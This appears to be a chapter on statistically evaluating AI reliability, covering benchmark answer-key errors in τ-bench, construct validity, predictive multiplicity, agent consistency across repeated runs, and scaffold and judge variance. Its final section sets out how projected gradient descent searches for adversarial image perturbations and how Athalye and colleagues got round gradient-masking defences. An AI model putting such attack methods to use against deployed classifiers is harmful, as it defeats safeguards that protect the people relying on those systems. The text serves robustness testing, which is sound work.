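For many purposes, the rule of three requires a manageable number of tests. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in 1,000 conversations needs about 3,000 conversations without a wrong refund, which it can simulate. Aviation needs far more. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for which the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

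In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used such calculations to argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of failures as programmers fix faults, also need too much testing.

Another idea is to run several separately written programs together, but Butler and Finelli questioned the assumption that such programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million runs. If they share a tenth of their failures, they would fail together about once in 100,000 runs.

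Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), which also considered arguments from good engineering practice. They accepted that combining different kinds of evidence can justify stronger claims, but not ones strong enough for the most demanding uses. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, while another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

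The main replies use evidence from before the test. Suppose an assessor knows the design and the record of similar programs, and is 90% sure that a new program fails once in 100,000 uses. The only other possibility the assessor considers is that it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, Bayes' rule raises the assessor's confidence in the lower failure rate to 99.4%. The tests alone would support only the claim that the program fails at most once in 1,000 uses.

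This result depends on the failure rate the assessor was worried about. If that rate was 1 in 10,000, the same 3,000 tests would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 92%, because a program with that failure rate has a 74% chance of passing them all.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, deal with doubt about a system's reliability by assuming the worst case that fits an expert's stated belief. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, the other 1% could mean that it always fails. The cautious estimate is then a failure chance of about 1 in 100 for the next use, a thousand times worse than the expert's figure. Tests without failures improve the estimate quickly at first, because they rule out a system that always fails.

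Another reply is to change the system so that engineers can calculate its failure probability by simple arithmetic, as *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes. The usual arrangement pairs a complex program with one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex program fails once in 1,000 uses and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has any fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 uses, as long as the doubts about the two are unrelated. A shop could do something similar by having a short, readable program check every refund that its agent proposes. The calculation covers only errors that the simple program can detect, such as a refund above the purchase price, and not rude or misleading advice.

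Prior evidence is harder to get for a neural network by itself. An assessor can learn little from its weights and so has to rely mainly on the record of similar networks, and that record may not apply to a new one.

### Wrong answer keys

These calculations all assume that the answer key is right. A few wrong labels can badly distort the results for a rare condition. Suppose the medical records in the screening example wrongly list 1 in every 1,000 healthy people as having a melanoma. The key then contains about 300 melanomas, 100 of them false, and a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of only 67%.

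Much larger errors turned up in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark whose designers intended each task to have only one correct final state. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked its airline and retail tasks by hand and listed corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, a passenger complained about a delay but did not want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allowed compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. In another, the policy permitted either no checked bags or three free ones, but the key accepted only the first.

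Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, only one of which the benchmark would accept. The researchers estimate that the errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

The count of 24 probably overstates the number of tasks on which a correct agent would be marked wrong, because at least one of the listed corrections only removes searches and a calculation, which don't change the database that τ-bench checks. The effect on scores still looks large. The highest accuracy is 58.8% in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which ranks agents on all 50 tasks, and 83.1% in its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the 24. Some of the difference could come from removing tasks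 that were also harder.

Errors in the key can change which model looks best. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models from 2025 on the original airline tasks and on their revised version:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The revision also made the instructions clearer, so the corrected keys do not explain the whole change. The initial six-point gap was small for a test with 50 tasks, so the original ranking was not very secure.

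A wrong answer key can also make an agent look overconfident, because an agent that solves a task and says it is sure may still be marked as failing. Rabanser and colleagues restricted their main analysis to the 26 clean tasks, and found that the agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better on those than on the full set. Consistency and robustness did not generally improve.

An answer key can contain errors even after expert review. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, went through double-blind annotation and then expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports many errors in part of the benchmark.

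Testers can catch some faults by running the official solution through the grader. When *Veritas* (2026) did this for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official solutions failed on 22 of 66 tasks. The set-up used for the check may have caused the failures, but any model tested in it would still have lost marks unfairly.

Testing an agent that does nothing is also useful. *Veritas* notes that on 24 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, the official solution doesn't change the database. An idle agent would therefore leave the database in the state the answer key requires, much as the program that always answers "no" matches the key whenever "no" is correct.

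Checking the grader's verdicts by hand gives an idea of how many errors remain. For *DocOps* (2026), a document-editing benchmark, people reviewed 128 verdicts and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were wrong passes and three were wrong fails, so the errors cancelled out in the average. The team also planted 180 faults in documents, and the grader caught 174.

### Whether the test measures the right ability

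A benchmark can have a correct answer key and plenty of tasks and still measure something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about that ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that remained. Almost all had a weakness somewhere:

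- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

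Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because candidates may not use calculators. A language model's score on that exam would not predict its performance with larger numbers, on which such models do worse. A required answer format can also distort a score. If an AI customer-service agent works out the right refund but reports it in a format that the grader cannot read, the score reflects its formatting rather than its service. By contrast, questions that appeared in a model's training data raise its score without any gain in ability.

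Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately and studying the failures to see whether they come from a weakness in the ability being tested. Another check is to compare scores across several benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on others (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish this ability from others (discriminant validity). If a customer service test ranks models exactly as a general knowledge quiz does, a shop has little reason to think the test measures customer service in particular.

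### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Even with a valid and precise accuracy figure, a patient can't know whether their own result is correct. Suppose two classifiers each correctly label 910 of 1,000 lesions, one from each patient. If their errors, 90 each, are on different lesions, the classifiers disagree about 180 of them. Accuracy gives a developer no reason to choose one classifier over the other, but the choice determines what 180 patients are told. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

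Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose two ways to measure it. They start with the set of models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin ε of the best one, which researchers call the Rashomon set. For each person, the conflict ratio is the share of these models that give the less common answer:

conflict ratio = min(models answering "yes", models answering "no") ÷ all models in the set

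The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 150 of 200 classifiers classify a lesion as harmless and 50 classify it as a melanoma, the ratio is 0.25. The second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. With δ = 0, it is the share of people for whom the models do not all agree.

Finding every model in the set is usually impossible, so Frohnapfel and colleagues train a few hundred and keep the accurate ones. They vary the model's settings and also resample the training data, and the resampling turned out to be crucial. In one experiment, they created artificial data in which half the points could not be classified better than by chance. Models trained on the same sample often agreed about these points, which hid the uncertainty. With resampled data, even 200 models gave a good approximation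 of the true conflict.

They also compared their shortcut with an exhaustive search, which is feasible for small decision trees. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people, and the full set of more than two million models did so for 52%.

Those percentages can sound more alarming than they are, since one dissenting model among two million is enough to count a person as disputed. Setting δ at 0.4 counts only people on whom the models are almost evenly split. In the experiments on artificial data and on US employment data, the margin ε was 0.1, so a model with 68% accuracy counted as comparable to one with 78%. Many developers would reject the weaker model, and a narrower margin would probably reduce the conflict.

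Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers give users a tool for calculating conflict ratios, and that a person review the cases with high ratios. They argue that this would help providers comply with the AI Act, which calls for information about accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could reply that reporting results by group is enough, and the researchers acknowledge that their advice to users goes beyond current duties. Cost is another obstacle, because training 200 large language models is expensive, unlike training 200 small classifiers.

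A high conflict ratio gives a doctor good reason to look at a lesion again. A low ratio is less informative, because the models may have been too similar to give conflicting results, or they may all have learned the same mistake from the same mislabelled images.

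## Measuring robustness with changed inputs and repeated runs

Once testers have decided what must stay stable and under which changes, they can measure robustness in two basic ways. They can score the system on ordinary data and on changed data, and report the drop in performance. Or they can treat each changed input as a test that the system passes or fails, and report the share it fails. The ISO/IEC draft standard on statistical tests describes both methods.

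To measure how much performance falls, testers need correct answers for both sets of data. If the change doesn't affect the correct answer, as when they rotate a photograph of a mole, they can reuse the original label. If they collect new photographs from another clinic, somebody has to diagnose those lesions too.

A stability test does not require labels. In one of the draft's examples, the tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text and checks whether the output changes. A shop could run this test on thousands of old customer messages that nobody has labelled. But the tester has to understand the change well enough to produce it on demand, and a system can pass by giving the same wrong answer both times.

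An early standard test with changed inputs was ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to labelled photographs, each at five strengths. Its main score compares a network's errors on the corrupted images with those of AlexNet. A second score subtracts the errors on clean images first, because otherwise a network could look robust just by being accurate on clean images.

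### How the two measures mislead

Suppose a change in conditions affects two agents like this (made-up figures):

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under original conditions | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy under changed conditions | 54% | 80% |
| Fall in percentage points | 6 | 10 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Agent A looks more robust by either measure of the fall in accuracy, yet it fails more than twice as often as agent B under the changed conditions. A shop choosing between them should compare their accuracy under those conditions, which is 54% for agent A and 80% for agent B. The fall is more useful to agent B's developer, because it shows that the change doubles the agent's failures. The share of accuracy kept can also make a system that guesses look robust. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25% before and after any change, so its robustness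 by this measure is 1.

Capping the ratio at 1 causes a smaller distortion. If a change has no effect, the measured ratio will still vary above and below 1 by chance, and the cap lowers only the values above 1. With a true accuracy of 83% and 130 independent attempts under each set of conditions, the capped ratio averages about 0.98. A score slightly below 1 is therefore not evidence that the change reduced accuracy.

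Measuring only the fall in performance also misses changes that cancel out. If a classifier loses 40 correct answers and gains 40 others, its accuracy stays the same. A test that compares the two results for each case counts all 80 changes as failures, even though half are improvements. Testers who have labels should report new errors and new correct answers separately.

The share of failed tests also depends on how testers count. If each of five rewordings independently changes the result for 10% of requests, then 41% of requests change under at least one of them. Testers could accurately report a 10% failure rate for this agent if they count each rewording as a separate test, or 41% if they count a request as failed when any rewording changes its result.

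An agent's results can change between runs even when nothing else does. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, two identical runs will give different results on 32% of tasks on average (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). So if a tester rewords the requests and 32% of the results change, the rewording may have had no effect.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from eight well-known language-model benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The changes were typos and spacing errors, stray quotation marks or blank lines around the question, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by a language model. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

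The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, so a typical change lowered accuracy less.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

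Typos lowered the accuracy of all three models by a similar amount, although the first two were leading models in 2025 and the third is a small open one. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 considerably more accurate, but the worst typing errors still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

Paraphrasing the questions had little effect on most models' performance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may handle rewording well, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by turning them into standard, machine-like prose. A shop that tests its agent only with such paraphrases could get an excellent result and still lose customers because the agent handles messages typed hurriedly on phones badly.

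The team also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let q be the share of versions of a question that the model answers correctly. The total variance of its right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q)

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from questions that the model answers correctly in some versions and wrongly in others. The second part made up roughly half the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

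Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance variation between runs, and they describe the wording share as an upper limit. A very accurate model can still have a high wording share. If a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and answers each of the other two correctly in half of its versions, its accuracy is 99%, yet wording accounts for about half of its variance.

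### Fifteen models on two agent benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. From τ-bench, they used the 26 airline tasks whose answer keys had passed checking. They also used 165 tasks from GAIA, where an agent has to browse the web, read files or run code to find a short factual answer.

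The team ran every task five times unchanged, with the models' randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. It also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One GAIA-style example turns a formal question about the population of France's capital into "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The team also changed formats, for example turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM".

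They calculated these scores, all of which run from 0 to 1:

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed |
| Trajectory consistency | 1 − the average difference between pairs of runs, calculated once for the mix of actions and once for their order |
| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
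| Robustness to faults, formats or paraphrases | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ original accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a rule violation × average severity of those violations) |

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe harm. They also report calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration measures whether an agent that says it is 80% sure succeeds 80% of the time, and discrimination measures whether it is more confident on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails.

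Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

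Most of the leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent, as in τ-bench, has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent on the open web, as in GAIA, can misread a question and start an entirely different search.

Most models had high scores, close to 1, for robustness to faults and formats, but the researchers warn that their changes covered only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice. The fault test may also have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19%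 chance of encountering a fault. An hour-long outage of a shop's order database would be a much harder test for the shop's agent.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limits of their study. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and the team used only one scaffold for each, meaning the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of the task and turns the model's outputs into actions. A language model judged the safety violations, and the choice of scores and weights is partly subjective. Setting randomness to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

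### Success on every run

An agent with 90% accuracy might have a 90% chance of success on every task, or it might always solve the same 90% of tasks and always fail the rest. Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. The first agent has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing five runs in a row on a given task, while the second passes all five on 90% of tasks. The second agent's failures are also easier to handle, because the operator can find out which requests it fails and send them to a person.

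τ-bench defines pass^k as the chance of success on all of k runs, whereas pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep one that works, but a customer whose refund goes wrong doesn't benefit from other runs in which it would have gone right.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus calculated both for coding agents. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all m. For a task solved in nine runs out of ten, pass^5 is 126 ÷ 252, or 0.5. The team then averaged the estimates over tasks. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If it had been equally likely to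 solve every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% in all five, so it could clearly do many tasks dependably.

The outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues also distinguishes the two 90% agents. The agent with a 90% chance on every task has a true consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, while the one that always solves the same 90% of tasks has a consistency of 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1. Two runs of the same task agree with a probability of (1 + consistency) ÷ 2, which is 82% for the first agent.

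With only five runs, however, the formula gives scores that are too high. Consider an agent that succeeds or fails on each run as if by tossing a coin. Its true consistency is 0, but five runs can never split evenly:

| Result of five runs | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed or all fail | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| Four of one and one of the other | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| Three of one and two of the other | 20/32 | 0.04 |

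The expected score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) ÷ 32, which is 0.2. For K runs and a true consistency C, the expected score is C + (1 − C) ÷ K. The 90% agent with a true consistency of 0.64 would therefore score about 0.71 after five runs. A tester can remove the bias from a measured score S:

corrected consistency = (K × S − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

This lowers 0.2 to 0 and 0.712 to 0.64. The finding that consistency is low holds despite the bias, because the true values are even lower. The bias also doesn't change the expected ranking of agents, as long as they all have the same number of runs. But a score from five runs is not comparable with one from 20. Scores from the study's earlier preprint should also be treated with caution, because readers found a mistake in its consistency calculation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the mistake in the later version.

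### Whether reliability simply follows accuracy

According to Rabanser and colleagues, improving accuracy would take care of reliability only if agents became perfect. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report certainty every time. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep appearing as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as the two 90% agents do.

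The reply is sound, but their consistency score depends more on accuracy than they suggest. An agent with an average success rate of *a* must have a consistency score of at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%. A developer who raises accuracy from 90% to 99% is therefore guaranteed a high consistency score. Reporting how far each agent scores above its minimum helps when comparing agents of different accuracy.

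They also consider the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, so they suggest testers leave out scores that conflict with a system's purpose.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text.

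Repeated runs that should give identical results often don't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101, so the order of addition changes the answer. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such sums.

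A provider's servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. In a September 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that nearly all such services give different outputs for the same input mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. Willison reports that the company rejects the common explanation that the processor's parallel parts simply finish in a different order each time.

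A rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable, and every later token depends on that pick. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to add a function to a piece of web software. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file, and later put the new function in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, and solved the task.

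The team recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's makers recommend. For each combination and temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Runs at temperature zero diverged later, in one case after a median of 56 tokens instead of 5, but their scores were no steadier.

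Setting the temperature to zero also reduced one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who does this to make results repeatable may therefore be measuring a different system from the one customers will use.

Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same input could be unreliable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that always taking the most probable token hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. If a model assigned almost equal probability to approving and denying a refund, it would give the same answer each time it received the same message, but the answer might change if the customer added a comma.

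Repeated runs reduce this noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

runs per agent = 15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median s of 1.5 points. A difference of 2 points then requires 9 runs of the full benchmark for each agent, and a difference of 1 point requires 36. Many developers announce gains of this size after a single run.

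### Model, prompt, scaffold and grader

Repeating a test with the same setup shows only how much the score varies under that setup. A different prompt, scaffold or grader could also change the score. Several studies from 2026 try to measure how much each of these contributes, using a method from educational testing. To find out whether pupils' marks depend on the examiner, an exam board has several examiners mark the same papers, then works out how much of the variation in marks comes from the pupils, the questions and the examiners.

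In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 30,000 attempts on nine agent benchmarks, including GAIA and τ-bench, and did a smaller analysis of 13 others. They estimated how dependably each of the nine would rank the same agents again, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, across different scaffolds, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

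Adding tasks does little to help with the second kind of ranking. Let M be the variance due to lasting differences between models, S the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n the number of scaffolds in the test. Even with infinitely many tasks, the dependability of a ranking of models cannot exceed

M ÷ (M + S ÷ n)

If M and S are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. The nine benchmarks had two or three scaffolds each, and unlimited tasks would have raised the figure by at most 0.10. Having so few scaffolds also makes the estimates imprecise. On a web-browsing benchmark, the estimated agreement between different scaffolds' rankings of models was 0.15, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

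Other results suggest that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. For coding agents, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the pairing, again with wide margins of error. In 15 comparisons of two models run in the same two scaffolds, changing the scaffold reversed the models' order only twice. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because these shares depend on which models are compared. The scaffold can easily decide which of two similar models ranks higher, but a weak model and a strong one will differ in any scaffold.

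There is less evidence for customer service. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o solved 67% of them in its best scaffold and 40% in its worst. The difference was four tasks, and the chance variation in a single run was about two tasks, so the scaffold might matter a great deal, but the test doesn't establish how much.

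When language models judge the responses, the choice of judge can cause more variation than anything else. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences that involved the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the judge's instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the margin of error by about half but cost nine times as much. The database check in τ-bench avoids this problem because a program does the grading. The problem could still affect the safety scores of Rabanser and colleagues, which relied on GPT-4o alone.

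Estimates of how much prompts affect test results vary widely. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance to prompts, while Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half to wording. The two studies measured different things. Messing compared four careful versions of the instructions and measured their effect on the average score, which depends mainly on the choice of questions. Romanou and colleagues included typos and stray characters, and looked at individual answers.

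Messing also tried a fifth version that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this version because it changed the required format. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the tester considers the fifth version a fair rewording.

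Ignoring these sources makes margins of error too small, and collecting more data does not fix that. In a simulation with chatbot comparisons, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because each interval had narrowed around the result for its own judge and prompt. Published intervals can have the same fault. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard calculates its intervals from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models appear clearly separated. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

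A shop that has already chosen its model and scaffold can treat them as fixed, but it still has to separate the effect of customers' wording from the agent's own variation. It could write each of 100 requests in three ways and run each version three times, which makes 900 conversations. Suppose pairs of runs on the same request end differently 12% of the time when the wording is the same and 20% of the time when it differs (made-up figures). The agent's own variation then accounts for 12 percentage points of the disagreement and the wording for the other 8. Even if the agent understood every phrasing equally well, 12% of pairs would still end differently.

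## Testing the worst case: attack searches and mathematical proofs

Tests with random typos, paraphrases and repeated runs show how often a system fails under typical changes. These tests can miss rare changes that would make it fail, just as tests with random noise missed the first adversarial examples. Rare failures matter most when someone, such as a customer seeking an undeserved refund, gains from an error. In a worst-case test, the tester therefore looks for any permitted change that produces a wrong answer.

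For n test images x with correct labels y, worst-case robustness, or robust accuracy, at size ε is

robust accuracy = (images for which the system answers y to x + r for every change r with |r| ≤ ε) ÷ n

A change of zero is one of the permitted changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Two measures of the size |r| are common. The maximum distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and the Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If black is 0 and white is 1, raising every value by 0.01 gives a maximum distance of 0.01 but a Euclidean distance of 3.9. A claim of robustness "up to 0.5" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

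### Upper and lower bounds

A tester can search for a permitted change that makes the model mislabel an image. Finding one shows that the model is not robust on that image. If the search fails, the image may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. The accuracy measured under a search is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower it. A mathematical proof can show that no permitted change makes the model mislabel an image. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because images without one may still be safe.

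Suppose a tester uses both methods on 1,000 images (made-up figures):

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 100 |
| Correct, but the search finds a change that causes an error | 300 |
| Correct, with a proof that no permitted change causes an error | 450 |
| Correct, but undecided | 150 |

Robust accuracy on these images is between 45% and 60%. A developer would report 60% after running only the search, or 45% after running only the proofs. Sampling error adds about three percentage points at either end, so the range for new images of the same kind is roughly 42% to 63%.

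Undecided images can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The tests used 10,000 images per network and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white. The last row is calculated from the others.

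| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds per image | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Possible robust accuracy | 66.0% to 72.6% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The standard network has more proofs, but the wider one could still be more robust. It may simply be harder to analyse.

### How an attack search works

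Most searches use the gradient, which describes how the network's loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. Here the loss rises as the network moves away from the correct answer. A common method, projected gradient descent, works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the image.
2. Calculate the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
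4. Bring back any value that has moved outside the permitted range.
5. Repeat hundreds or thousands of times, then try again from other starting points.

If the limit is 0.03 and each step is 0.01, a pixel value of 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps but go no further. The method is efficient because one gradient calculation covers all the pixels. However, it relies on the gradient to find errors, so it can miss nearby ones that the gradient doesn't lead to.

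### Defences that hid their weakness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but offered no mathematical proofs. Seven defences worked by making gradients useless. The team circumvented six of these completely and one partly, using changes no larger than the developers had allowed. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh.

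A defence can hide a weakness from an attack search without removing it, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search can't use it to decide how to change the image. But the network is as fragile as before, and changes that push values to the next level still reach it.

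Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the network with the rounding in place but leaving it out when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the search. Some other defences alter each image at random, which makes the gradient from a single run misleading, so the team averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

They also list warning signs that a tester can check for:

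- A search that takes one large step succeeds more often than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Trying random changes turns up errors that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't produce many more errors.
- Some images survive even when the search may change them without limit. It could then turn any image into a picture of something else, so a working search should always succeed.

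These signs don't catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls for a measure of how strongly a network masks its gradients, because designing a special attack for each suspicious network takes a lot of time.

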